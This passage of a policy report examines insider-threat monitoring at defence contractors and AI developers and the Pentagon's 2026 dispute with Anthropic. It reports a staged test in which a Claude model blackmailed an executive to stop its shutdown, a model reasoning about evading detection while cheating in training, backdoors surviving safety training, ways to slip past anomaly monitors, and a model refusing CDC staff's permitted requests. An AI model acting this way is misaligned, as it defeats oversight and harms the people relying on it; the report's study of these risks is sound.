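The inspector general also asked the NSA and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, to search their past incidents for any they should have reported. Both disagreed, and the matter was unresolved when the audit came out. The audit's figures therefore cover the military services and two support agencies, and show very little about the intelligence agencies.

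Congress and the Pentagon also differed on who counts as an insider. In 2016 Congress widened the definition to anyone who has, or once had, authorised access to the Pentagon's information, networks or other resources. The Pentagon's directive still covered only people eligible for classified information or sensitive positions, and officials told DoD OIG that they were updating it. The wider definition would cover an uncleared cloud administrator who keeps GenAI.mil running, but probably not an engineer who trains a commercial model and never uses a defence system.

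### Inspections of cleared companies

DCSA inspects the security programmes of companies that hold facility clearances, but far less often than the rules require. According to GAO, it was due to review 9,611 contractor facilities in fiscal 2023 and completed 3,618 reviews, or about 38%. DCSA officials said they found 1.5 to 2.5 times more weaknesses for every year a review was late.

DCSA recorded 815 security violations in fiscal 2025. Of these, 59% were data spills, in which classified information ends up on an unclassified system, and only 6.5%, or about 53, were access breaches or unauthorised disclosures. But contractors reported most of the violations themselves, and they can report only what they notice. The figures are therefore much better evidence about carelessness than about theft, because a misplaced secret file is fairly easy to notice, while a careful thief tries to avoid detection.

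In September 2025, DCSA's list included 1,032 unresolved weaknesses, according to GAO. The largest group, 231, concerned companies' procedures, including those of their insider-threat programmes. Another 204 concerned training and briefings.

A perfect inspection result wouldn't show that a programme works. A company could meet every minimum standard in DCSA's *Industrial Security Letter* (2026) without knowing whether anyone would notice an employee copying a model. It could easily test this by having a trusted employee copy a worthless file of the same size as the model and timing how long it takes someone to ask about it.

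Some AI developers may get less attention from DCSA than traditional defence companies do. If a developer's staff see classified material only on the government's premises or another contractor's, DCSA can assign the company to a central office that oversees about 5,000 such facilities. DCSA staff in all 12 of GAO's focus groups had complaints about this office, including that it was short of staff. DCSA planned 800 to 1,200 remote reviews of such facilities in fiscal 2026. A remote reviewer can read a company's plan and training records, but will find it harder to tell whether the company follows the plan.

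In 2023 DCSA asked the Pentagon for hundreds of additional inspectors and computer-security specialists. By September 2025 the Pentagon had adopted none of the proposed options. In August 2026 it gave GAO a plan to fix the staffing problem by the end of September 2027 by moving people into inspection jobs and changing how often facilities need a review. If the new intervals are longer, DCSA will complete a larger share of its required reviews without inspecting any facility more often.

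### What studies of past spies show

The Pentagon has studied spies for decades through its personnel security research centre, PERSEREC. *Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947-2015* (Herbig, 2017) uses published sources to compare 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offences. These offences include ordinary spying, leaks and work as an unregistered foreign agent.

An earlier edition suggests that money has become a less reliable warning sign. It covered 173 spies, 37 of whom had started spying since 1990, according to The Washington Times (2008). Only five of the 37 are known to have been paid, while almost half showed allegiance to a foreign country or cause. Before 1990, only about a fifth had ideological motives. If this still holds, the financial checks in continuous vetting will miss many spies. But 37 cases is a small sample, and a researcher working from newspapers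 can easily miss a secret payment.

The Defense Department's Office of Inspector General (DoD OIG) listed five of the most noted disclosures by department insiders since 2001. Two of the insiders, Edward Snowden and Harold Martin, worked for contractors, and the other three worked directly for the government. That is 40%, compared with the roughly one-quarter of people in continuous vetting who work for contractors. The difference doesn't support any conclusion, because the list has only five cases and the auditors chose them because they were famous. A share calculated from every known spy since 1947 would also mislead, because agencies used to contract out much less of their computer work. Agencies need the number of contractor insider cases per thousand contractor employees with similar access, over a recent period.

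These studies also leave out spies whose cases remain secret. History News Network quotes a warning in the 2002 edition, which covered 150 cases, that government records contain more cases than researchers could describe.

The best-known spy cases offer little support for routine monitoring. Graves (2026), in *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial*, recalls that Robert Hanssen spied for Moscow for more than two decades while working in FBI counterintelligence. The FBI identified him only after it obtained evidence from a Russian source. At the CIA, Aldrich Ames passed polygraph tests while living far beyond his visible means, and officials missed or explained away the warning signs. Their cases predate modern monitoring software, which might have flagged some of their searches. But both men knew how their employers looked for spies, and an engineer who helps run a host's security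 tools would have the same advantage.

### How monitoring software scores behaviour

Monitoring software collects records of logins, file transfers, printing and removable drives, and sometimes of emails and badge swipes. It uses them to estimate what is normal for each employee, then scores each new day by how far it departs from that. A simple version subtracts the employee's average from the day's figure and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the figure usually varies:

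*z* = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*

If a clerk usually transfers 2 gigabytes a day, with a standard deviation of 0.5, a day with 4 gigabytes is four standard deviations above average and gets a score of 4, which is very unusual. Real products combine many such scores and compare each person with colleagues in similar jobs. They may also add points for events such as a resignation. An analyst then reviews everyone whose total passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more insiders but also flags more innocent people.

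A thief who copies slightly more each week can gradually raise the amount that the software treats as normal. Comparing the thief's copying with that of colleagues helps detect this, unless no colleagues do similar work.

### Three insiders among 200 false alarms

Suppose a contractor has 20,000 employees, four of whom are malicious, and its software flags 80% of malicious employees and only 1% of the others. It will flag about three of the four insiders (0.8 × 4 = 3.2) and about 200 innocent people (0.01 × 19,996 ≈ 200). Only about one alert in 63 is correct, because innocent employees outnumber malicious ones by about 5,000 to one. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem.

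If each alert takes two working days to investigate, the 203 alerts will take 406 working days, or nearly a year's work for two investigators. The investigators will also learn that alerts are nearly always wrong. After clearing 60 people in a row, they may spend less than two days on the next person, who could be the insider.

An innocent employee's chance of having been flagged grows each time the software runs. If it runs monthly and each month's errors are independent, about 11% of innocent employees, or 2,270 people, will be flagged at least once in a year. In practice the errors probably aren't independent, because the same night-shift workers and frequent travellers will be flagged repeatedly. Fewer people would then come under suspicion, but some would stay under it for years.

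The table compares this case with three variations. The second check catches 90% of the insiders who reach it and wrongly flags 5% of the innocent people who do. The third row assumes two of the four insiders are among the 200 employees who can access a model's weights, which is plausible if foreign services recruit people for their access.

| Group checked | Malicious | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
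|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 employees | 4 | 3.2 | 200 | 1.6% |
| The same, with a second check | 4 | 2.9 | 10 | 22% |
| 200 people who can reach the weights | 2 | 1.6 | 2 | 45% |
| 1,000 simulated employees | 70 | 56 | 9 | 86% |

A second check removes most of the false alarms and misses few additional insiders, provided it uses different evidence from the first. An analyst who only rechecks the same score adds nothing. Checking a smaller group helps even more, but the company may then miss the other two insiders.

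### Why good test results may not carry over

The last row of the table shows why detectors do so well in research papers. Companies rarely publish their employees' emails and logins, and there are too few confirmed insiders to test software on, so researchers often use synthetic records from Carnegie Mellon University. One widely used version simulates 1,000 employees, 70 of them malicious. When 7% of the workforce is malicious, 86% of the example detector's alerts are correct, compared with 1.6% at the contractor with the same error rates.

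Papers also often report accuracy, the share of all people or events that a detector classifies correctly. At the contractor, a program that never flagged anybody would be 99.98% accurate. It is more useful for a buyer to know how many alerts the software raises in a week and how many of those are right.

The simulated employees also behave much more predictably than real ones. The people who write a simulation decide what normal and malicious behaviour look like, and a detector can learn their assumptions. Real staff change teams, cover for sick colleagues and lose their laptops, and malicious insiders may know about the software and avoid the behaviour it flags. Testing on a company's own logs removes some of these problems, but an insider whom nobody has caught will appear in the records as a normal employee.

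Companies rate their own programmes more favourably. DTEX's *Insider Risk Costs Hit $19.5M USD Per Year* (2026) describes a survey by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, which found that dedicated insider-risk programmes prevented an average of seven incidents each in 2025. It also found that 49% of organisations rated their programmes as very or highly effective. Some 42% now use AI to detect or prevent insider risks, and nearly half name fewer false alarms as the main benefit.

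These figures deserve considerable scepticism, because nobody can directly count incidents that did not happen, and DTEX sells monitoring software. The survey covered 354 organisations, all of which had suffered at least one serious insider incident, so it provides no comparison with organisations that had none. A less flattering finding, that organisations took an average of 67 days to contain an incident (down from 86 in 2023), may be more reliable. In RAND's terms, an insider with a fast, uncapped connection could copy a one-trillion-parameter model in a little over two hours.

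### Normal behaviour for an AI engineer

Most monitoring software treats a large file transfer as one of the clearest signs of theft, but AI engineers move huge files every day. They save intermediate copies of models, send them between clusters and load them for testing. Suppose an engineer moves 20 terabytes on an average day, with a standard deviation of 5. Copying a compressed trillion-parameter model adds 0.5 terabytes and raises that day's score by 0.1, too little for anyone to notice. The clerk in the earlier example would score 1,000 for the same copy.

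Other common warning signs also work poorly, because normal work can trigger them. Engineers log in at three in the morning to restart training runs that have failed. Safety researchers ask models about weapons and hacking because that is their job. An integrator's engineer may support one agency this month and another the next, and may have only two or three colleagues in a similar role, so monitoring software has little to compare them with. Linwei Ding's theft from Google was the opposite case, a real theft in which the text he copied into his notes was tiny compared with a model.

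A file's destination is probably a better signal than its size. Software can check whether each transfer of weights matches a scheduled job and an approved machine, and alert somebody when it doesn't. The check needs an accurate list of jobs and machines, which a research team that changes its plans every day may not have.

A company can also make suspicious behaviour easier to detect by restricting access to the weights. If engineers work with the weights only through restricted software, as RAND recommends from its third level up, nobody has an ordinary reason to read the file directly, so a single attempt is worth investigating. That attempt would be hard to pick out among thousands of others if 500 people could copy the file freely. Restricting access also helps prevent theft, and it may improve monitoring more than better software would.

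### Privacy, whistleblowers and foreign-born staff

Monitoring collects a lot of information about people who have done nothing wrong. Emails and browsing records can reveal an illness, a divorce or a search for another job. Weak internal controls increase the risk to privacy. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that gaps in documentation and privacy monitoring had left the department's insider-threat programme vulnerable, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. At an AI developer, most of the people monitored may have no clearance and no part in any defence contract.

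Whistleblowers have particular reason to worry about these programmes, because an employee preparing a complaint may open old files outside their usual work, save copies and write to an outside office, much as a spy might. Tom Schiller, who complained to a Pentagon hotline about Microsoft's digital escorts, was a contractor of the kind these programmes monitor. President Obama's order forbids the programmes to target lawful whistleblowing, but software can't determine from a list of file names whether someone's activity is lawful. Employees who know this may keep quiet, which would also weaken security, because their complaints are one way agencies learn about problems that contractors haven't explained to them.

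Staff born abroad are likely to attract more false alarms, even if the software never records where anyone was born. They more often have relatives abroad, travel to see them and write messages in other languages. Suppose 5,000 of the contractor's 20,000 employees were born abroad, and the software wrongly flags 3% of them and 1% of other employees. Each group then gets about 150 false alarms, so a quarter of the staff gets half the false alarms. AI companies recruit heavily from abroad, and some of these people could easily work for a foreign competitor instead.

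Statistics on past spies give some support to both sides. The 2008 edition of the Pentagon's PERSEREC study found that spies who had started since 1990 were more likely than earlier ones to be naturalised citizens, but 65% of American spies were still native born, according to Secrecy News's account of the study. The study covered only American citizens, so it can't settle anything about foreign nationals at an AI company. In *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration*, Nowrasteh (2021) assembled a much larger set of 1,485 identified spies who targeted the government or private organisations on American soil. Nowrasteh argues that the benefits of measures against spying should outweigh their costs, which would have to include the engineers a company loses.

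Defenders of the programmes reply that foreign services do put pressure on people through relatives at home, so a company that ignored foreign ties would leave those employees without help. They also point out that insiders are not always spies. David Cattler of DCSA said the contractor who killed his co-workers at the Washington Navy Yard in 2013 acted out of personal resentment and possibly mental illness, according to DVIDS, the military's news service. A programme that notices such a person early may be able to help. At the Energy Department, most of the roughly 250 insider incidents reported in 2017 were unintentional, according to Fox News, and many accidents call for training more than punishment.

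Good records can also clear people who are wrongly suspected. Trenchant blamed another employee for Peter Williams's thefts, and a log of who had used portable drives might have revealed the mistake.

Defenders of monitoring have the stronger case for closely watching the few systems that hold model weights, secret documents and logs, because few staff are involved and the possible damage is very large. Their case for using software to score everyone's emails is much weaker, because the alerts would often be wrong. A company that uses such software should publish its false-alarm rate for different groups of staff, let people see and correct the information that led to an accusation, and route complaints to inspectors general through a channel that its own monitoring team can't read.

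### Treating AI agents as insiders

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks in several steps, using tools to run commands or change files. A host could use agents to maintain servers, and an integrator could use them to sort an agency's documents. These agents would need some of the permissions that make human administrators risky. Pistillo and colleagues report that personnel can already create agents on GenAI.mil that work with the Pentagon's sensitive unclassified data.

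Pistillo and colleagues, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, want agencies to adapt their insider-threat methods to such models. Before deployment, testers would put a model in the setting where it will work and try to provoke it into misusing its access. After deployment, the agency would monitor the model continuously and block harmful actions. It would also limit the model's permissions, so that a model that got past the tests and the monitoring could do little damage. The rules would define in advance which behaviour would lead to a model losing its access.

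The evidence behind the proposal comes mostly from staged experiments. Graves describes one from 2025, in which Anthropic gave a Claude model control of a fictional company's email. The messages showed that an executive planned to shut the model down that afternoon and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers, and most showed some tendency to blackmail. By May 2026 Anthropic reported a blackmail rate near zero for a later Claude model. Pistillo and colleagues accept that a model that misbehaves in such tests won't necessarily do so in real use, though they cite a few odd incidents outside the laboratory.

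DCSA published a bulletin on AI and insider risk in June 2026. Its survey figures match those DTEX published in February. In the survey, 92% of organisations said generative AI had changed how employees access and share information, but only 13% had formally made AI part of their business strategy. 18% had fully integrated AI management into their insider-risk programmes. Nearly half had little or no visibility into what their AI agents were doing, and 19% treated agents as equivalent to human insiders.

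The survey ended in September 2025 and covered organisations in North America, Europe, the Middle East, Africa and Asia-Pacific. It wasn't a sample of cleared American contractors, and every organisation in it had already had an insider incident. The figures are reasonable evidence that many large organisations had not yet decided how to supervise AI agents. They don't show how many of DCSA's contractors are in that position, but DCSA could ask them during its inspections.

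Graves argues that AI agents hold an insider's position, with trusted access, some freedom to act and a process that is hard to inspect, even though they don't betray anyone for money, ideology or ego. Agencies should therefore recheck them regularly, as they recheck cleared staff. Investigators ask about a person's debts, relatives and past jobs because these might explain a future betrayal, but those questions don't make sense for a model. The checks would also need to be much faster than human vetting, because an average Top Secret case takes eight months and a developer may have replaced the model by then.

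The comparison with people also fails in ways that matter more in practice, because testers can copy a model, pause it and ask it the same question 10,000 times. They can sometimes examine its internal activity too. Graves cites an Anthropic technique that turns some of this activity into readable text. In one case, the text contained reasoning about how to avoid detection while the model cheated on a training task. An agency would need the developer's cooperation or its own copy of the weights to use such methods.

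Copies of a model also don't behave like independent employees. If a flaw makes an agent send documents to the wrong place in a certain situation, every copy that meets that situation may do the same, so the base-rate calculation for 20,000 separate people doesn't apply. One confirmed alert may justify stopping all the copies at once, which would be absurd with human staff. Stopping them could halt an operation that depends on them.

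Calling the agent an insider could also distract investigators from the person who controls it. If a host's administrator tells an agent to copy the weights, the administrator is the thief. Each agent should have its own account, and the log should record the model version and the person who gave each instruction. Otherwise, a corrupt employee could blame the software, and a contractor could present its own poor supervision as a fault in somebody else's model.

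An agency would also have to repair the damage to its analysis. According to Graves, Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said in April 2026 that AI "co-workers" would help to draft key judgments within a couple of years. If one of them later proves unreliable, the agency will need to find every report it helped to write and decide which conclusions to reopen. The contractor can fix the model, but only the agency can review the reports, and only if it recorded which ones the AI worked on.

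## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over supplier control

Insider-threat programmes watch individual people, but in 2026 the Pentagon argued that an entire company, its supplier Anthropic, was dangerous. Officials feared that Anthropic would disable or alter Claude if it disapproved of a military operation. Anthropic sued, and the lawsuits produced sworn evidence about whether a developer can interfere with a model after a host has installed it on a classified network, a subject contractors rarely discuss in public. Anthropic swore that it couldn't, and the government offered almost nothing to contradict it. What a developer could put into the next version is a harder problem, and it became the government's main argument only later.

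### A contract dispute becomes a security designation

Anthropic's terms for military users allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, while discussing with Anthropic whether to add Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked the company to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two bans, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

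On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused two days later. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he stressed that Anthropic had been the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks.

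On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. Hegseth also barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even outside defence, though the government later conceded that no law allowed this. The formal determination followed on 3 March. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, had written the security case against Anthropic while negotiating with it. On 4 March he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

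Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges under the newer law.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, from the 2011 defence authorisation act | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product |
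| Early ruling | 26 March: suspended the designation | 8 April: left the designation in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the Pentagon, by two votes to one |
| Appeals | The government appealed against the early ruling | Anthropic asked the full court for a rehearing on 13 October |

The two main rulings conflict less than they seem to. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote for the D.C. Circuit majority, had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). But the designation he upheld is enough to keep Claude out of the Pentagon's systems. The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because since 2018 it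 had overturned panels that sided with the executive in three major cases.

Without waiting for the courts, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff in early March to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by the start of September. On 10 September Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved and the rest would follow by the end of the month, Vincent reported. Palantir's Maven system had switched months earlier. Lin's injunction expressly left the Pentagon free to change suppliers, so it didn't prevent any of this.

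### What Anthropic could do to an installed model

Michael's four-page memo of 2 March contained the government's whole rationale for the section 3252 designation. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also thought the model could "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data and might contain hidden biases or backdoors. In a sworn declaration on 17 March, he said Anthropic's leaders were "reasonably likely" to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation.

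Anthropic answered with declarations from its chief science officer and from Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public-sector business. The table compares their statements with how new versions reach the network.

| Possible interference | Anthropic's sworn answer | How delivery bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Shutting Claude off during an operation | It cannot access or shut down an installed model | Supports Anthropic, though the host could do it |
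| Changing Claude's behaviour during an operation | Any change requires a whole new model | Supports Anthropic, unless someone at the host swaps the file |
| Letting the model drift | An installed model cannot change on its own | Supports Anthropic |
| Hiding a flaw in a new version | The Pentagon and the cloud provider test every version first | Answers only part of the worry, because tests can miss a backdoor |
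| Refusing to supply new versions | It offered to help the Pentagon change supplier | Leaves the power in place; the old model works but falls behind |

Ramasamy swore that Anthropic's role ended at delivery. If so, the companies that could have switched Claude off were its hosts, Palantir and AWS. Hosts sometimes withdraw services, as Microsoft did with some of the Israeli defence ministry's subscriptions.

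A developer may still have some influence over the host. Palantir and the other platform companies had agreed to Anthropic's usage policy, so Anthropic could in principle have accused a partner of breaking it and demanded that the partner stop. The Pentagon's strongest evidence concerned this kind of pressure. The media reported that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about Claude's part in the operation on 3 January to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that a question from an Anthropic executive had raised "material doubts" about whether the company would make its software stop working.

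Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company didn't object to the use, and Lin found no sign that Anthropic had done anything to stop it. The episode shows that a developer's executives may ask a host uncomfortable questions about a secret operation, which an agency could reasonably dislike, but it isn't evidence that they could access the model.

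In his next declaration, a week after the first, Michael dropped the claim about a shutdown during an operation and discussed only the risk from updates. Government lawyers later wrote that real-time access was not the Department of War's "true concern". Lin took the change as a sign that the original reasons were a pretext. Whatever the officials' motives, the government had come close to conceding that Anthropic could not interfere with an installed model.

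That concession has limits. Lin called Anthropic's account undisputed because the government produced no evidence against it, and her order doesn't describe any independent inspection of the classified network. Executives can swear only to what they know, and an engineer who had secretly built a way into the system would be unlikely to have told them. Michael said the Pentagon was auditing its existing Anthropic technology for malicious or accidental intrusions, but government lawyers never claimed that the audit had found any. The lack of such a claim makes hidden access less likely, though the court had no details of how thorough the audit was.

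### What a new version can carry

To update a Claude model, Anthropic trains a complete replacement and hands it over, because developers can't patch a model as they would an ordinary program. The Pentagon and the cloud companies then ask the new model questions that imitate real work, and compare its answers with those of people and earlier models. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests, though it responds to feedback. If the model passes, it replaces the old one. Anthropic therefore has one opportunity per version to change Claude's behaviour, and the Pentagon has one opportunity to reject the change.

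Katsas thought this still left Anthropic with a lot of control. The company shapes Claude through training, he wrote, and the Pentagon can't rely on AI systems "that remain trapped in amber". Michael's comments to reporters support him, because if the best model changes every month, an agency that refuses all updates will soon have a poor one.

Lin was less worried because the Pentagon decides when to install a new model, and the government had offered no evidence that its tests would miss a deliberate flaw. The government could have cited published experiments in which backdoors survived safety training and ordinary test scores barely changed. That research supports the government's later argument better than its own filings did.

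But the same research applies to every other supplier. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, meaning one whose workings outsiders can't fully inspect. An agency that replaces Claude with ChatGPT or Gemini to avoid a poisoned update then depends on another company's training staff. That is safer only if Anthropic was more likely than its rivals to sabotage a model, and Lin found no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would do so.

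Developers can also affect an agency's work without meaning harm. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public-health agency, used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its staff's requests. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix this. Nothing in the court record suggests malice or negligence, but the case shows that a limit created in training remains in the model wherever it is deployed. Claude Gov refuses less, and has a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score. The monitor can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores. If someone at the host can see them, the host has another sensitive log to protect.

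### A rogue employee, an open refusal and foreign control

Officials and judges used "risk" for several very different dangers. One is an employee who secretly alters a model against the wishes of both the developer and the agency. Another is a company that openly refuses to allow certain uses. A third is a company that a foreign state owns or can pressure. Michael's memo combined elements of all three. He described Anthropic's contract terms as an "operational veto", called the company a "hostile party", and warned of backdoors of the kind a saboteur might plant.

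Insider-threat practice was designed for rogue employees. Background checks, monitoring and limits on access reveal or prevent something that a person wants to hide, so they are of little use against a company's published policy. In the Anthropic dispute, the terms were already in the contract, so there was nothing to detect. The official who runs a contractor's insider-threat programme is also a senior figure in the same company, and cannot be expected to report the board for a decision it has announced publicly.

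The government has other tools for dealing with foreign control, including the ownership review that a company undergoes for a facility clearance. Section 3252 also seems to have been aimed mainly at foreign enemies. A 2012 Pentagon instruction implementing it described the danger as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". By the time Lin ruled, the government's only remaining argument specific to Anthropic was that it couldn't trust the company. It based that argument on Anthropic's public criticism and questions about military uses, not on foreign ownership. The Pentagon had also granted Anthropic its Top Secret facility clearance while both restrictions were in force, and the Pentagon's records show no concern about supply-chain risk before March 2026.

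If a company openly refuses to allow a use, an agency can negotiate or buy from someone else. Lin thought ordinary procurement powers would have been enough, especially as Amodei had repeatedly offered to help move the work. Michael thought the restrictive terms themselves met the legal definition of a supply-chain risk. Lin rejected this because section 3252 concerns covert acts by adversaries. Katsas accepted an argument similar to Michael's under the 2018 law, which he read as covering manipulation whatever the motive.

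Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought that "manipulate" had to mean something deceptive, since it appeared in a list with words such as "sabotage". On her reading, the law doesn't cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its restrictions. Her reading fits insider risk better, because an agency needs different defences against a secret act and an announced one. The best argument for the majority is probably that a commander who loses a tool during a battle may not care whether the act was secret or announced.

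Treating a refusal like sabotage may also make agencies less safe, because a supplier that has seen Anthropic's experience may hesitate to tell the Pentagon that a model is unreliable for some task. In a brief to the California court, 38 employees of AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage this kind of professional debate. Anthropic's lawyers argued in its petition for a rehearing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) criticised the wider definition for leaving contractors uncertain, though CCIA is not neutral, as it is a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court.

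The dispute could have made a rogue employee more likely. An engineer who strongly supported Anthropic's restrictions and thought the military would ignore them might have felt justified in secretly building them into the model. There is no evidence that anyone did. But checks of debts and arrests would not identify such a person, and a public quarrel between an agency and its supplier is a good time to review who can change the training code.

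### Why a developer might stay involved

A developer usually knows more than its customers about how its model fails. In an email to Michael in January, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's proposals came from its understanding of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that the company wasn't second-guessing how the military ran operations. Anthropic thought Claude wasn't reliable enough to control lethal weapons by itself. It also worried that a surveillance system built on Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

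An agency would be foolish to ignore such warnings. A language model can make mistakes, and the danger grows when it acts with little supervision. A developer that hears about failures can correct them in the next version, but unreported faults may stay in the installed model for months because the model can't improve by itself.

But Anthropic's own evidence weakens the case for relying on its restrictions as a safeguard. It swore that it couldn't see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its policy, which Lin called "purely contractual". If a unit had used Claude to direct a weapon, Anthropic wouldn't have known unless somebody told it. A developer needs access to check for misuse, but more access increases the insider risk. Independent testers inside the government could do some of the checking if they knew what the developer knows about how the model fails.

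### Why an agency might refuse any dependence

According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its restrictions. He later described this as an "approval role in the operational decision chain". Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any power beyond its usage policy. But even an offer to grant exceptions works only if the company answers the phone and officials can tell it enough about a secret operation to get a decision, and both may be impossible during an attack.

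The military can also object on principle, because elected politicians and the officers under them answer for military decisions, while a company's executives answer to its shareholders. Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable" but that no vendor would have a veto. Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that a supplier creates when it reserves control over lawful uses of a critical system. Thayer works for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, and had filed a brief in the D.C. Circuit supporting the government. Even if Anthropic behaves well, a contract that permits only some uses will cause trouble whenever it is unclear whether an operation is permitted.

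None of this requires an agency to believe that the supplier is a saboteur, and the government's conduct suggests that many officials didn't. Hegseth considered compelling Anthropic to keep supplying Claude. His announcement told the company to continue its services for up to six months, even though the company supposedly might interfere with operations. By April, news reports said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. Each decision may have had practical reasons, since removing a tool overnight is also dangerous, but together they fit a dispute about who sets the rules much better than a fear of hidden code.

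### What rival suppliers accepted

Vincent reported that the companies that signed the Pentagon's May 2026 agreements accepted "lawful operational use". The complete contracts are not public, so outsiders can't fully compare the terms. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that other suppliers had never raised its concerns, but he said this during a negotiation and had an obvious reason to say it.

OpenAI's published account is the most detailed. OpenAI says it would also guard against surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons, but with its own filters and security-cleared staff. Amodei called these protections "safety theater" in an internal message that The Information, a technology news site, published in March. He runs OpenAI's main rival and wrote the message hours after losing the Pentagon's business, so it is weak evidence about how well the filters work.

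If both companies described their systems accurately, those filters would give OpenAI more live control over a working classified system than Anthropic ever had. The Pentagon still accepted OpenAI's arrangement and excluded Anthropic, which suggests that it cared most about the contract. Katsas reached much the same conclusion when he rejected Anthropic's free-speech claim, writing that the Pentagon had excluded the company for its "refusal to assent to a contract term that the Department deemed essential".

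An agency that is worried about interference should therefore ask who can change a filter, whether the change takes effect without the agency's approval, and whether the model keeps working if the developer's filter stops. These are different from the questions that dominated the dispute. A promise to allow all lawful uses doesn't settle any of them, and it wouldn't stop a corrupt employee from interfering.

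### Copies that the agency holds

An agency could reduce its dependence by keeping its own copy of each approved model on machines it controls. Because an installed model doesn't change, the copy would keep working after a dispute with the developer or the host. Open-weight models already offer this. For other models, the agency would need the weights, the software that runs them, and a legal right to keep using both after the contract ends.

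The Pentagon doesn't seem to have a settled approach to acquiring intellectual-property rights in military AI. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* calls its strategy "conflicted" and explains that the military needs to be able to modify and upgrade the systems it buys. Developers will probably resist handing over their most valuable product for others to modify. They might more readily accept a sealed copy that the agency could open only in agreed circumstances, such as the company going bankrupt or suddenly refusing to supply the agency.

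A copy held by the agency is also one more copy that could be stolen, so it needs the same protection as the original. Holding it moves some of the insider risk from the company's administrators to the government's, and doesn't protect against a backdoor that was in the model on delivery. Unless the agency can train models itself, the copy will fall behind newer ones, so it is better as an emergency reserve than as a permanent replacement.

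### Tests before an update goes live

Acceptance tests let the agency compare a new version with the old one before switching. They detect some kinds of change much better than others. Suppose a developer quietly trains its model to refuse one in ten questions about choosing targets. A tester who asks fifty such questions has a more than 99% chance of seeing at least one refusal, since the chance of seeing none is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. To enforce a policy through the model, a company has to make it refuse requests that the agency actually makes, so testers know which requests to try.

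A saboteur could make a model misbehave too rarely for ordinary testing to catch. If a tampered model misbehaves on one ordinary prompt in 100,000, a test with 10,000 prompts has only about a 10% chance of catching it. The testers would need about 300,000 prompts for a 95% chance. If the model misbehaves only when it sees a secret phrase that nobody would type by accident, even millions of ordinary prompts won't expose it. The agency would then have to rely on inspecting the weights, checking the developer's training records, and limiting the harm any one answer can do.

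The agency should also keep the previous version so that it can switch back in minutes if the new one causes trouble. A new model could first answer a copy of the day's questions while analysts continue to use only the old model's answers. This trial delays improvements by days or weeks. In an emergency somebody will want to skip it, so the rules should specify in advance who can approve that, and it shouldn't be the developer alone.

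### More than one supplier

Michael, who has called relying on one model a mistake, said users of Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. He was defending his own decision, and he gave reporters no test results. But the migration does show the drawback of relying on one supplier. Even with the defence secretary's full support, the Pentagon needed more than six months to move its classified work, and in the meantime it had to keep using a supplier that it called a security threat.

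A second model reduces that delay only if the agency has already installed it, tested it and connected it to the same document libraries. The agency's analysts also need some practice with it, because instructions that work with one model may work badly with another. It probably makes sense for most agencies to prepare a second model this way for the few tasks that can't stop, and to accept a slower change for the rest.

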